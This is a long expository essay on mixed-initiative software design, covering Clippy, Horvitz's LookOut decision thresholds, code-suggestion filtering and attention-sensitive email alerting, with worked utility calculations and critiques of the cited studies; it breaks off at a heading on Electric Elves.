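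Repetition made the interruptions worse. SIGCIS's *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, a short commentary by a historian of computing, says that even new users came to find the Assistant obnoxious once it had made the same suggestion several times. It also reports a remark by Chris Pratley, a Microsoft engineer, that the team had optimised the Assistant for first-time use. If so, this may explain why, as Sinofsky recalls in his memoir, unusually extensive early testing produced more praise than most people would now believe. Someone who meets the Assistant once in a usability laboratory may well like it, but a single session doesn't show how they would feel after dozens of suggestions.

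Remembering refusals would have required little technology. The Economist explains Bayesian learning with a bag that starts with one white marble and one black one and gains a marble after each observation. Let white stand for accepting help with a letter and black for refusing it. After ten refusals the bag holds one white marble and eleven black ones, so the estimated chance of acceptance has fallen from one in two to one in twelve. A program could store those two counts for each tip and stop offering it when the chance became too low. Hui and Boutilier (2006) later built a richer model of whether a user would accept help and how much it would be worth. A preliminary user study gave encouraging results but suggested problems with their prototype.

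Many people blamed the character. The Office team had relied on research by Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford, who found that people respond to computers socially, much as they do to other people. Nass applied the same idea to the paperclip and called its behaviour "abysmal" (quoted in BBC Science Focus, *We all hated Clippy the Microsoft Office assistant*). Trower describes, for example, how most of the characters did a little dance when the user saved a file, and how one that looked like Einstein sneezed when asked to leave. The team also routed ordinary messages through the Assistant, such as the question about saving a file, so users who never wanted advice still had to deal with it.

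Luke Swartz, a Stanford undergraduate, studied users' responses to the Office Assistant more systematically than anyone at Microsoft seems to have done in public. He interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different assistants. In *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, he found that an assistant's appearance, its behaviour and the label people attached to it could each affect their response. The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* reports his conclusion that both the concept and its implementation were flawed, and that the letter tip was the main fault. Some of his interviewees found the Assistant helpful or even entertaining.

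Swartz's results suggest that the character probably mattered, but much of what people called rude was bad timing and repetition, which would also have been annoying in a plain text box. The SIGCIS commentary contrasts the Assistant with the red line under a misspelled word, which is also unsolicited but lets the user deal with it later. The red line has no face and doesn't interrupt, so the comparison can't show whether people objected to the character or to the interruptions. A better test would have compared complaints from people who kept the paperclip with complaints from those who switched to the plain Office logo, one of the alternative characters in Office 97.

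## LookOut and its thresholds for acting, asking and doing nothing

Horvitz's LookOut, a calendar assistant for Microsoft Outlook, used a calculation to decide what to do, instead of a fixed rule like the one behind the paperclip's letter tip. Each time the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened an appointment with the details filled in. Researchers have since used the same calculation in other tools, including ones that suggest code.

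### From an email to an appointment

Suppose a colleague writes on Monday, "Could we meet tomorrow at 3 to go over the budget?", and the user opens the message on Tuesday. LookOut passes the header, subject and body to a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half relevant to a calendar and half not. For each new message, the classifier estimates the probability, p, that the user will want to see the calendar or make an appointment.

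If p is low, LookOut does nothing. If p is in a middle range, it asks whether the user would like an appointment, which is close to a permission request. If p is high, it acts without asking. It works out the date from the day the colleague sent the message, so "tomorrow" in a message sent on Monday means Tuesday. It then opens the calendar and drafts an entry with the date, time and subject, which it leaves for the user to correct and save.

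A vaguer message, such as "let's get together later in the week", doesn't contain enough detail for LookOut to fill in an appointment, so it shows the whole week and the user picks a slot.

LookOut also has to decide how long to wait before offering help. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. The delay grew with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve, and LookOut times its offer to match. It can also adapt the timing to an individual user. After asking a question, it waits longer for the answer if p is high, and longer still if it detects the user saying "hmm". If no answer comes, the optional animated character makes an apologetic gesture and disappears.

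Users can choose a manual mode, in which LookOut acts only when they click its icon. They can still have a red tick appear on the icon whenever the program would have acted by itself. This is a sensible way to introduce such a system, because people can judge its guesses for a few weeks before letting it act by itself.

LookOut keeps learning from use. If the user opens the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stores that message as relevant, and it retrains on a schedule the user can set. These labels require no effort from the user, but some will be wrong. Someone who agrees to a meeting by phone may never open the calendar, so LookOut gets no signal that the invitation mattered.

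### Deriving the threshold

There are four possible outcomes if LookOut can only act or do nothing. The user either has the goal of scheduling or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. If u is the utility of an outcome, the expected utilities are:

EU(act) = p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)

EU(no act) = p × u(no act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(no act, no goal)

At the threshold probability, p*, the two are equal. Setting them equal and collecting the terms gives:

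p* × [u(act, goal) − u(no act, goal)] = (1 − p*) × [u(no act, no goal) − u(act, no goal)]

The bracket on the left is the gain from a wanted action, and the bracket on the right is the loss from an unwanted one. Solving for p* gives:

p* = [u(no act, no goal) − u(act, no goal)] / {[u(no act, no goal) − u(act, no goal)] + [u(act, goal) − u(no act, goal)]}

The threshold is the loss from an unwanted action divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a wanted one.

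Suppose making an appointment is worth 1 if the user wanted it and 0 if not. Doing nothing is worth 0.9 if the user didn't want an appointment, and 0.3 if the user did and now has to make it by hand. Compared with doing nothing, acting loses 0.9 when the appointment is unwanted and gains 0.7 when it is wanted, so p* is 0.9 ÷ 1.6, or about 0.56. LookOut should act if the probability that the user wants an appointment is above p*, and do nothing if it is below.

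The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, which makes the rule easier to use. LookOut lets users set its thresholds directly, and someone who chooses 0.8 has in effect decided that an unwanted appointment does four times as much harm as a wanted one does good. The ratio also changes with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted window is worse for someone who is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold. A large screen lowers it because the window is less of a nuisance there. Being in a hurry also lowers it, because a missed chance to help then does more harm.

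### Adding the question

Asking adds a third line to the calculation. Say a question is worth 0.8 if the user wants the appointment, since it causes a short delay, and 0.7 if not, since it interrupts for no reason. Its expected utility is 0.7 + 0.1p. The same method now gives two thresholds:

- Asking beats doing nothing when p is above 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29.
- Acting beats asking when p is above 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.2) = 0.78.

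LookOut should therefore ask when the probability is between 0.29 and 0.78. The old threshold of 0.56 no longer matters, because asking is better at that point than either acting or doing nothing.

Suppose the user can undo an unwanted appointment with one click, which raises the utility of an unwanted action from 0 to 0.6. The expected utility of acting becomes 0.6 + 0.4p, which exceeds that of asking once p is above 0.33. The lower threshold stays at 0.29, so the range in which LookOut should ask shrinks to between 0.29 and 0.33.

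| Probability that the user wants an appointment | Do nothing | Ask | Act, no undo | Act, with undo | Best without undo | Best with undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.64 | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.72 | Ask | Ask |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Ask | Act |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.96 | Act | Act |

Even at 0.3, asking is only 0.01 better than acting or doing nothing. If an undo option raised the utility of an unwanted action to 0.62, asking would never be strictly better than both.

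Asking is never the best option if it is worth no more than acting or doing nothing at the probability where those two are equally good. This assumes that doing nothing is best when the user certainly doesn't want help and that acting is best when the user certainly does. Without undo, acting and doing nothing are both worth 0.56 at that probability, and asking is worth 0.76. If a question bothered the user enough to lower the value of asking by a further 0.2, perhaps because it arrived during a phone call, it would never be worth asking. LookOut would then act when the probability that the user wants help was above 0.56 and otherwise do nothing.

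Undo helps only if the user notices the mistake. If the user notices half of the unwanted appointments, and the rest are worth 0 as before, the average utility of an unwanted action is 0.3 instead of 0.6. The upper threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.67, and LookOut should again ask over a wide range of probabilities. An undo button is therefore a much weaker reason to skip the question if the software acts while nobody is watching, and no reason at all if the action can't be undone, such as sending the invitation to six colleagues.

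### The twelve principles

Horvitz opens the paper with twelve principles for mixed-initiative interfaces. He presents them as a list, but most change a particular term in the calculation.

| Part of the calculation | Principles |
|---|---|
| The probability p | Consider uncertainty about the user's goals (2); remember recent interactions (11); keep learning by observing (12) |
| The gain from a wanted action | Automate only where it adds real value (1); let the user refine the result (9) |
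| The loss from an unwanted action or question | Take the user's attention into account in timing (3); make poor guesses cheap (7); behave politely (10) |
| The utility of doing nothing when help is wanted, and of acting when it isn't | Make it easy to start the service directly, and to stop it (6) |
| The list of options | Ask when uncertain (5); do something less precise when uncertain (8) |
| The comparison itself | Choose the action in light of costs, benefits and uncertainties (4) |

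The sixth principle has two opposite effects. A button that stops the service makes unwanted action less harmful, so the software can act on weaker evidence. But the software should hold back more when users can start the service with a button, because inaction then does less harm. Suppose one click on LookOut's icon gives users most of what they wanted, and the utility of a missed appointment rises from 0.3 to 0.7. Without undo, LookOut should then do nothing up to a probability of 0.67 and ask only between 0.67 and 0.78.

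The week view follows the eighth principle. This fallback is easy to derive from utilities, though Horvitz doesn't do so. Suppose that, for a user who wants an appointment, the right date has a utility of 1, a wrong date 0.5 and a view of the week 0.8. If LookOut has the right date with probability q, filling it in has an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.5q, which is better than the week view only when q is above 0.6.

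### Testing the assumptions

Horvitz reports no controlled comparison between people who used LookOut with its thresholds and people who used a fixed rule or the manual mode, and he gives no error rate for the classifier. The case for the thresholds is mathematical and depends on several conditions, all of them doubtful. If the probabilities and utilities are right, and each email is a separate decision with one possible goal, then no other way of choosing among the three options has a higher expected utility.

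The probabilities have to be calibrated, so that a prediction with a p of 0.8 is right about eight times in ten. Half of the training messages were relevant to a calendar, but the proportion is surely lower in most inboxes. If the classifier gives a message 0.8 under the training proportions, the evidence in the message favours scheduling by four to one. If only one message in ten in the user's inbox is relevant, the odds become 4 to 9 and the right probability is 0.31. Without a correction, LookOut would open an appointment when even asking the user is barely justified. Retraining on the user's own mail could fix this, provided the stored messages had the same proportion of relevant messages as the inbox.

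Someone also has to know the utilities, and intuition about them can be wrong. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested a task much like LookOut's. In experiments with 150 and 400 people, participants used a copy of Outlook's inbox in which software highlighted sentences that seemed to request a meeting. One version mostly made false highlights and the other mostly missed real requests, but both classified half of the messages correctly. The researchers had expected people to prefer the version with fewer false highlights, but participants thought it was less accurate and were less willing to accept it.

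Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that users recovered more easily from false highlights than from missed requests. A reader can ignore a false highlight but has to enter the date and time by hand when the system misses a request. They didn't measure the harm from each kind of error separately, but the explanation fits the formula, since a small loss and a large gain produce a low threshold. The result might well reverse for a program that opened a window or started talking each time it detected a request. A designer therefore has to measure the utilities for a particular design rather than look them up for "scheduling".

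The third assumption is that there is only one goal to consider. But a message can ask the user both to move a call and to send some slides. The program then needs a line for each possible action and may have several questions to choose from.

The last assumption is that each email is a separate decision. Suppose 40 messages arrive in a day, each with a p of 0.35. Asking is the best choice for each one by itself, so LookOut asks 40 questions, but by the fortieth a needless question is surely worth less than 0.7. The calculation also leaves out the benefit that an answer about one message improves the estimates for later ones. The first omission makes LookOut ask too often and the second too rarely, and we can't tell from the model which matters more.

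By 2007, Horvitz was describing a much broader problem, in which a system would have to notice by itself that it could help, divide the task into parts, decide which parts suited the person and which the machine, and combine the results. He thought the research was still at an early stage. One of his ideas was software that would listen to pilots and air traffic controllers and warn them of misunderstandings like the one before the 1977 accident at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. Missing such a misunderstanding is so much worse than a false alarm that the threshold p* would be close to zero. Even small errors in the probabilities could then turn a useful warning system into one that interrupts crews all day.

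### From principles to guidelines

Twenty years after LookOut, Microsoft researchers turned this kind of advice into a checklist. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) reduced 168 recommendations from companies, articles and research papers to 18 guidelines. Eight correspond to Horvitz's principles (he was a co-author). These eight include timing services to suit the user's situation, making them easy to start, dismiss and correct, and doing less or asking when in doubt.

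The team asked 49 design practitioners to look for examples of the guidelines in 20 popular products. They found 313 cases in which a product followed a guideline and 277 in which it violated one. The guideline on timing was among those they most often marked as irrelevant, because many of the products did nothing until the user asked.

The first draft included two recommendations about handing over decisions, which were to inform users when to take control and to fall back on a human where appropriate. Amershi and colleagues found few examples of either and merged both into the guideline on doing less when in doubt. The merger was reasonable for music recommendations and photo albums, but it removed the advice that designers of today's agents might need most. Horvitz's fourth principle also has no clear successor, since none of the 18 guidelines is about weighing the expected costs and benefits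 of acting. The study tested whether the guidelines were relevant and clear, but not whether products that follow them work better.

### When to show a code suggestion

The calculation itself returned in research on programming tools. In 2022, GitHub Copilot displayed a suggestion in grey text whenever a programmer paused, and the programmer could press a key to accept it or simply go on typing. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, with Horvitz again among them, asked when it should stay silent. They measured utility in time. A suggestion takes time to generate and to check. If the programmer accepts it, editing it replaces writing the code from scratch. If the programmer rejects it, the writing still has to be done. The threshold for showing a suggestion is:

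P* = (time to check + time spent waiting) / (time to write the code − time to edit the suggestion)

Suppose checking a suggestion takes 3 seconds, waiting 0.5, writing 20 and editing 6. P* is then 3.5 ÷ (20 − 6), or 0.25. This calculation is equivalent to LookOut's formula. A rejected suggestion wastes 3.5 seconds and an accepted one saves 20 − 6 − 3.5 = 10.5 seconds, so LookOut's formula gives 3.5 ÷ (3.5 + 10.5), which is also 0.25.

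But the researchers couldn't estimate the times accurately. Their best model explained only 13% of the variation in how long programmers took to check a suggestion, hardly better than always guessing the median, and they considered editing and writing times even harder to predict. They therefore gave up calculating P* for each suggestion and estimated only the probability that the programmer would accept it. They set their cut-offs so that programmers would have rejected about 95% of the hidden suggestions.

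Mozannar and colleagues' method for filtering code suggestions worked fairly well. Their data came from 535 Microsoft employees who wrote Python for two weeks, saw 168,807 suggestions and accepted about a fifth of them. One model used the code and the programmer's recent behaviour to decide whether a suggestion was worth generating, and a second also considered the suggestion itself. Programmers had accepted 22.5% of suggestions in the test data, so if a filter had hidden suggestions at random, 77.5% of those hidden would have been ones that programmers didn't accept. The method did much better than that, but with a trade-off. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

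| Suggestions hidden | Hidden suggestions that programmers had rejected | Accepted suggestions lost |
|---|---|---|
| 25.3% | 94.7% | About 6% |
| 52.9% | 91.3% | About 20% |

With the milder setting, the system also avoided generating 12.9% of the suggestions. The stricter setting would have shown fewer suggestions, but it would have hidden a fifth of the ones programmers used.

The team describes its probabilities as well calibrated, with an average error of 0.10. That is accurate enough when the asking range runs from 0.29 to 0.78, as in the LookOut example without undo. With undo, the range is only 0.04 wide, so the average error is more than twice its width. A wrong choice there does little harm, because the three options are almost equally good.

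In an earlier study by the same group, 21 programmers looked back over 1,096 suggestions and labelled what they had been doing at the time, such as thinking about new code or checking a suggestion. With these labels, the accuracy of predicting whether a programmer would accept a suggestion rose from 61.9% to 83.6%. Acceptance evidently depends a great deal on what the programmer is doing, which the estimates miss because Copilot's logs don't record it.

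Maximising acceptance is also risky because it can favour short suggestions, which are more likely to be correct but less likely to save time. The researchers took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each off at every possible length, and used a model to select the fragment that programmers were most likely to accept. When the prompt already contained at least one line of the solution, the selected fragment fell within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 of the problems. For at least 40, it was only the first token, which may be a single word or symbol.

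All of these results come from replaying old data, and the team said only a user study could show whether programmers became more productive. GitHub put a minimal version of the method into Copilot and reported that similar filters raised the acceptance rate. The results of later trials of other filters are hard to interpret. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion (2024)* describes a two-week trial with 34 developers in which the unfiltered version apparently beat at least one filter on a combined score for quality and timing. The researchers took this as a sign that the score was imperfect.

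De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, ran larger live experiments at JetBrains, which makes programming software. Filters raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language, while the share of code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%. None of these falls was statistically significant, but the groups were small and the share fell in all three languages. The last column of the table above also gives reason to expect a fall. An acceptance rate rises if the software shows fewer completions, even when the programmer gets less help.

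Their other experiment bears on the assumption that each decision is separate. A model that stopped about 20% of requests before the software generated anything reduced the number of generated completions per user by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues think people changed how they worked with the tool, which created more occasions for a suggestion. Testing a filter on old logs can't reveal such a change, because the recorded behavior can't respond to the filter.

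Even with better prediction, designers still have to choose what to predict. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) reports an accuracy of 92.2% on data with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions. But the most important inputs were the version of the programming software and the developer's past acceptance rate. A filter like this may mostly identify developers who tend to accept suggestions, rather than suggestions that are useful.

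Microsoft has since moved the decision about whether to act into the model that writes the suggestions. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a single model that returns either an edit or an empty response, which means no suggestion. The developers call the principle "Earn each intervention" and cite the 2019 guidelines for it. LookOut's users could make it act more or less readily by changing two numbers, but programmers can't read or adjust most of that trade-off in the Copilot model.

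In a live comparison, the new model and accompanying changes to the editor reduced dismissed suggestions per user by 10.06%, but the reduction was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. A simpler change seems to have reduced dismissals more. The developers kept the same model but stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing, and dismissals fell by 22.40%.

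## Priorities and the cost of interrupting someone

LookOut timed its offers by how long people usually spend reading an email, but the harm an interruption does also depends on what the user is doing at that moment. A system that can wait may do better than one that must speak up at once or stay silent. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) applied this idea to email in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*. They built Priorities, a family of prototypes at Microsoft that estimated how urgent each incoming message was and decided when to tell the user about it. Deferring here means postponing, because the user eventually gets every message.

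### The cost of a late message

Priorities sorts messages into classes by how quickly they lose value while nobody reads them. Each class has a fixed loss per minute, and a text classifier estimates the probability that a message belongs to each class. The average loss per minute, weighted by those probabilities, is the message's expected criticality:

expected criticality = sum over classes of (loss per minute in the class × probability of the class)

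Suppose a colleague writes at 2:00, "Can you send me the budget figures for this afternoon?" The classifier gives it an even chance of being urgent, which means a loss of 5 cents a minute, or ordinary, which means 1 cent. Its expected criticality is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 cents a minute. (All the prices in this example are invented.)

The fixed rate is a simplification. Horvitz and colleagues point out that news about a meeting usually loses value faster before the meeting than afterward, when the recipient can do little with the news.

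The classifier learned from about 1,500 messages, roughly half of them high priority. It used features such as whether the message went to the user alone or to a mailing list, the sender's position in the company relative to the user's, future dates, direct requests and phrases such as "as soon as possible". To check the estimates, one of the researchers scored 200 of their own emails from three days on a scale from 1 to 100. Horvitz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.9 between these scores and the computed criticality. This is a very good result, but it comes from one person who had helped design the system.

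### The cost of an alert

The other half of the calculation needs an estimate of what the user is doing. Priorities' most advanced version used a Bayesian network, like the one in Lumière, with states such as focused writing, light reading, a meeting in the office and travel. The evidence included the calendar, the time of day, approaching deadlines, keyboard and mouse activity, and sounds in the room. Each kind of alert has a cost in each state, and the expected cost is again a weighted average:

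expected cost of alerting = sum over states of (cost of this alert in the state × probability of the state)

If a pop-up costs $1.20 during focused writing and $0.20 during light reading, and the system is 90% sure the user is writing rather than reading, the expected cost is 0.9 × $1.20 + 0.1 × $0.20 = $1.10. A window that covers the user's work until the user closes it costs more than one that appears at the edge of the screen and fades.

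### A message held for ten minutes

People check their email without being told to, so an alert saves only the time between now and the moment when the user would have looked anyway. This gives the rule for sending one:

value of an alert = expected criticality × (expected time of the next check − time now)

net value = value of the alert − expected cost of alerting

Priorities should send the alert if its net value is positive. Suppose the system expects the user to check email at 2:30. The user is writing when the budget message arrives, but closes the document at 2:10 and opens a news site, so the probability that the user is focused on writing falls to 20%.

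| Time | Value of an alert | Expected cost of alerting | Net value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | 30 × 3 = 90 cents | 110 cents | −20 | Hold |
| 2:05 | 25 × 3 = 75 cents | 110 cents | −35 | Hold |
| 2:10 | 20 × 3 = 60 cents | 40 cents | +20 | Deliver |

The ten-minute delay cost 30 cents and the alert cost 40, for a total of 70. An immediate alert would have cost 110, and leaving the message until 2:30 would have cost 90.

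When the rate of loss is fixed, an alert becomes less valuable as the user's next check approaches, so delay alone never makes a message worth an alert. The alert goes out at 2:10 because the user's situation has changed. If closing the document had also meant that the user would open the inbox within five minutes, the alert would have been worth only 15 cents, and the system should not have sent it.

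The rule can lead the system to interrupt too early. If the message loses 5 cents a minute instead of 3, an alert at 2:00 is worth 150 cents and costs 110, so the system interrupts the user immediately. Waiting until 2:10 would have cost only 90 cents, 50 for the delay and 40 for the interruption. This happens because the rule compares an alert now only with no alert, not with a later one.

Horvitz and colleagues also considered combining messages. If two messages are each worth 60 cents as alerts, neither justifies an interruption that costs 110 cents. But if a single alert about both costs 115 cents, their combined value of 120 cents exceeds the cost by 5 cents. They warned that adding the values can overstate the total when the messages cover the same subject, because the second message then adds little new information. Several AI agents serving the same user could combine their questions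 in the same way.

Most people who tried Priorities used the version that Horvitz and colleagues distributed widely within Microsoft. It sorted email by criticality, played different sounds for different levels of urgency, and could forward important messages to a phone or pager when the user had been away for a while. Only a test version, Priorities-Attend, weighed the value of an alert against the disruption it would cause. The paper reports no comparison of people working with and without it.

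### Putting a price on interruptions

The scheme depends on what an interruption costs, but the 1999 paper doesn't specify where those numbers should come from. In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), Horvitz and Apacible asked users how many dollars they would pay to avoid a given kind of interruption in a given situation, and they report that people were comfortable answering. In one example of the system's running estimates, a phone call had the highest expected cost and a small silent alert the lowest. Adding a chime to the small alert raised its expected cost more than enlarging it did.

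Users don't want to state the cost of an interruption every few minutes, so the system has to predict it. Horvitz and Apacible filmed people over the shoulder as they worked in their offices, while software recorded their computer activity, their calendar, nearby conversation and whether they were facing the screen. The participants then watched the video and marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost. They could separately give each level a dollar value. The software learned from these labels to predict the cost using only the recorded events. It also predicted how long it would take for the cost to drop, for example until the start of a low-cost period of at least five minutes.

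One participant's five hours of video produced 9,384 two-second slices. The researchers built the model on a random 85% of them and tested it on the rest. But the participant's state changed only 202 times in those five hours, so nearly every test slice must have been almost identical to neighbouring slices in the training set, and the test probably overstates the model's accuracy. Training on four days and testing on the fifth would better indicate how the model would perform in use.

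A later system, from Horvitz, Koch and Apacible's *BusyBody* (2004), didn't need the video. During a training phase, it interrupted users from time to time to ask how interruptible they felt, and it learned to predict their answers from their computer activity, meetings and location.

Laboratory experiments measured some of the harm directly, whereas a price that people name is only their opinion of it. In web searches, people took longer to read a message, and longer to return to the search, when the message was unrelated to what they were looking for. In another search task, early interruptions made people more likely to forget their goal than late ones. Priorities' formula can take the stage of the task into account if someone defines the states finely enough. But the cost of an alert in that formula doesn't depend on the subject of the message, so it is no lower when the message is relevant.

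Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) studied what people do without alerts by turning off participants' email notifications for the second week of a field study. While notifications were on, about a quarter of them led participants to switch immediately to the email program, usually for a short visit. Without notifications, some people checked their email less often, but others checked it more. Participants knew that notifications distracted them but still valued them highly for the awareness they gave.

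This is a problem for Priorities, because its formula assumes that the user's own checks cause no disruption. Someone who opens the inbox every ten minutes to look for new messages also loses concentration. A few well-timed alerts might disrupt that person less than no alerts would, provided the person trusts the system enough to stop checking.

### Bounded deferral

Bounded deferral is a simpler policy that needs fewer estimates. If the user is busy when a message arrives, the system holds the alert until the user is free or a set time limit runs out, whichever comes first.

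The policy is only useful if busy periods are short. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005), in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, measured them with a tool that let Microsoft employees define "busy" by rules about which program they were using and whether people were talking nearby. Over three working days, between 10 am and 4 pm, 113 people had 4,803 busy periods. These averaged 43 seconds, and the great majority ended within one to two minutes.

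The researchers then used a week of email from two employees to calculate how many messages would have interrupted them while they were busy. With a limit of four minutes, the number fell from 20 to 4 for a program manager and from 80 to 0 for a lead developer. For the developer, a limit of just over one minute was enough to remove all of these interruptions from urgent email, and three minutes was enough for email of medium urgency. The data support a limit of about four minutes for ordinary email and one or two minutes for urgent email. However, the researchers calculated these results from logs, and nobody worked under the policy during the study.

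The paper calls its estimates of waiting time worst cases, because a message usually arrives after a busy period has already begun. That is true for any single busy period, but a message that arrives at a random moment is more likely to fall in a long busy period than in a short one. The published busy periods average 43 seconds, with a standard deviation of 52, so a message that arrives while someone is busy would wait about 53 seconds on average, which is longer than the average busy period. This effect may also explain the program manager's four remaining alerts. Half of this person's busy periods ended within about 25 seconds, but a disproportionate share of the email arrived during the few long ones.

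The definition of "busy" matters much more than an extra ten seconds. The published figures imply that each person was busy for only about ten minutes a day between 10 and 4. By contrast, the two people who had labelled their own videos classed 20% and 29% of their time as high-cost. For one of them, a software developer, a high-cost period lasted 202 seconds on average. The rules may have counted a pause in a conversation or a quick look at another program as free time. If so, an alert sent in that gap would still interrupt someone who was concentrating, and a four-minute limit would seem to work better in the logs than it did in practice.

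### When a limit makes sense

Achlioptas and Horvitz (2005), in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, worked out the best limit mathematically. Let c be the cost of interrupting a busy user, f(t) the loss from reading the message t minutes late, and g(t) the probability that the user is still busy after t minutes. An alert to a free user costs nothing. The expected total cost of a limit t is:

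W(t) = g(t) × [c + f(t)] + ∫₀ᵗ −g′(s) f(s) ds

The first term covers a user who stays busy until the limit and so suffers both the delay and the interruption. The integral covers a user who becomes free earlier, at some time s, and suffers only the delay until then.

Suppose a busy user has the same chance, λ, of becoming free in each minute. Waiting slightly longer adds to the loss at the rate f′(t), but it also gives the user a chance to become free, which saves c. It is worth continuing to wait as long as:

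f′(t) < λ × c

If an interruption costs 120 cents and busy periods last four minutes on average, λ is 0.25 per minute and the dividing line is 30 cents a minute. The budget message loses 3 cents a minute, so it should wait until the user is free, with no limit on the delay. A message that loses 50 cents a minute should interrupt at once.

A limit on how long to hold a message is useful when the message will start to lose value faster. Suppose a message loses 3 cents a minute for eight minutes and then 50 cents a minute, because a call is about to start. The system should hold it for up to eight minutes, then interrupt if the user is still busy. There is only a 14% chance of that, so usually no interruption is necessary. If the fast loss lasts only briefly, though, waiting until the user is free may cost less. Achlioptas and Horvitz therefore choose by comparing the cost of interrupting at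 the limit with the cost of waiting indefinitely.

So if the rate of loss is constant, as Priorities assumed, a limit like the four minutes in the email study is never the best choice in this model. But the model also assumes that a busy person is equally likely to become free in every minute, which may be wrong. If it were right, the standard deviation of busy periods would equal their average, but it was higher (52 seconds against 43). This could mean that someone who has been busy for a while is likely to stay busy, in which case a limit can make sense even for a message with a constant rate of loss. It could also just mean that some people have longer busy periods than others. A limit also has a practical benefit, since users can understand it and rely on it even if the software's estimates are wrong.

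### Help on demand or help after a pause

AI assistants have revived the question of timing, now for help with tasks rather than email notifications. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) compared help on request with help triggered by inactivity. Its 66 participants worked on sliding-block puzzles, moving cars aside so that a red car could leave the grid. Each puzzle started with $3, which fell by one cent a second and by another five cents for each move the AI made. Participants earned a bonus based on what was left.

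One group of 22 could press a button for help and choose how many moves they wanted. Another 22 chose, before each puzzle, how long they would have to be inactive before the AI stepped in and how many moves it should make. The remaining 22 had no help. The AI was a search algorithm, not a language model, and it always found the shortest solution, so the first two groups got help of the same quality.

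| | Button | Timer | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pause before help | 4.7 seconds | 7.3 seconds | Yes |
| AI moves per puzzle in which people used help | 24.2 | 21.1 | No |
| Rating of the AI's helpfulness (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 5.0 | No |
| Rating of the quality and amount of help (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 4.8 | No |

The two groups made similar progress on the puzzles and had similar amounts of money left. Neither got significantly further than the people who had no help, and the timer group ended with less money than the unaided group.

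The claim in the paper's abstract that the timer group had more positive perceptions of the AI is too strong. The differences in ratings became significant only after the researchers adjusted for how often people had used help or how far they had got. Having a button or a timer could affect both of those, so adjusting for them can mislead. The researchers also tried three adjustments on each of five groups of questions, and only four of the 15 results were significant. The result is suggestive, but a larger experiment could well overturn it.

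One finding does support Lumière's designers, who had treated a sudden pause as a sign that someone needed help. In the button group, the typical pause before someone asked for help was longer than about 92% of that person's other pauses in the same puzzle. But the players were losing a cent a second and had little reason to stop except to think, so a pause would be less reliable evidence during ordinary desk work.

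The timer is also a mild form of unrequested help. Its users had chosen the delay themselves, much as LookOut's users could set their own thresholds, and a player who knows that help will come after seven seconds can request it by waiting. The users' favourable comments therefore don't show that people would welcome an assistant that decided when to help.

Studies of assistants that do more of the choosing are only partly consistent with this one. In a 2024 study by Emily Kuang and colleagues, summarised by Luo and colleagues, people looked for usability problems with help from a conversational assistant partly operated by a hidden person. They preferred suggestions that came just after a possible problem appeared, but the timing did not significantly affect their performance. Valerie Chen and colleagues (2025), however, found that a coding assistant that offered suggestions unasked could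 improve both programmers' productivity and their experience.

Together these studies support the older view that timing affects how people feel about help, but they give weaker evidence that better timing improves the work. The timer in the puzzle experiment measured only inactivity and did not weigh the harm of waiting against the disruption of interrupting, so the experiment did not test the central idea of Priorities.

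Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding*, raise a more basic objection: mixed-initiative systems adjust their timing within a given task but rarely check whether the task itself is missing something. Suppose a user is writing a report from last month's sales figures, and a colleague's email mentions in passing that those figures were wrong. The email contains no deadline or request, so a system like Priorities would probably rate it as ordinary and hold it while the user concentrates. Meanwhile, every paragraph the user adds will need rewriting. To detect this, the system would have to connect the email to the report, which neither of Priorities' two cost estimates does. A language model can read both and might make the connection. Kaur and colleagues don't test their argument with an experiment, and they warn that an agent that intervenes without restraint can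 overwhelm or misdirect the user.

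## Electric Elves and the person who does not answer

If LookOut asks whether to open an appointment and gets no reply, it gives up, and the user loses only an offer. Silence does more harm when other people are waiting for the answer. Suppose an agent asks its user at 2:55 whether she will make her three o'clock meeting, but she is in a lift with no signal. The agent can keep waiting for her reply while five colleagues sit in the meeting room, or it can cancel the meeting without her answer and risk being wrong.

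Researchers at the University of Southern California ran into this problem in 2000 with Electric Elves, a system of personal agents for their own group. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011, first published in 2002) describes what went wrong and how they fixed it. The paper is about adjustable autonomy, in which control passes between agent and person during a task.

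### What the agents did

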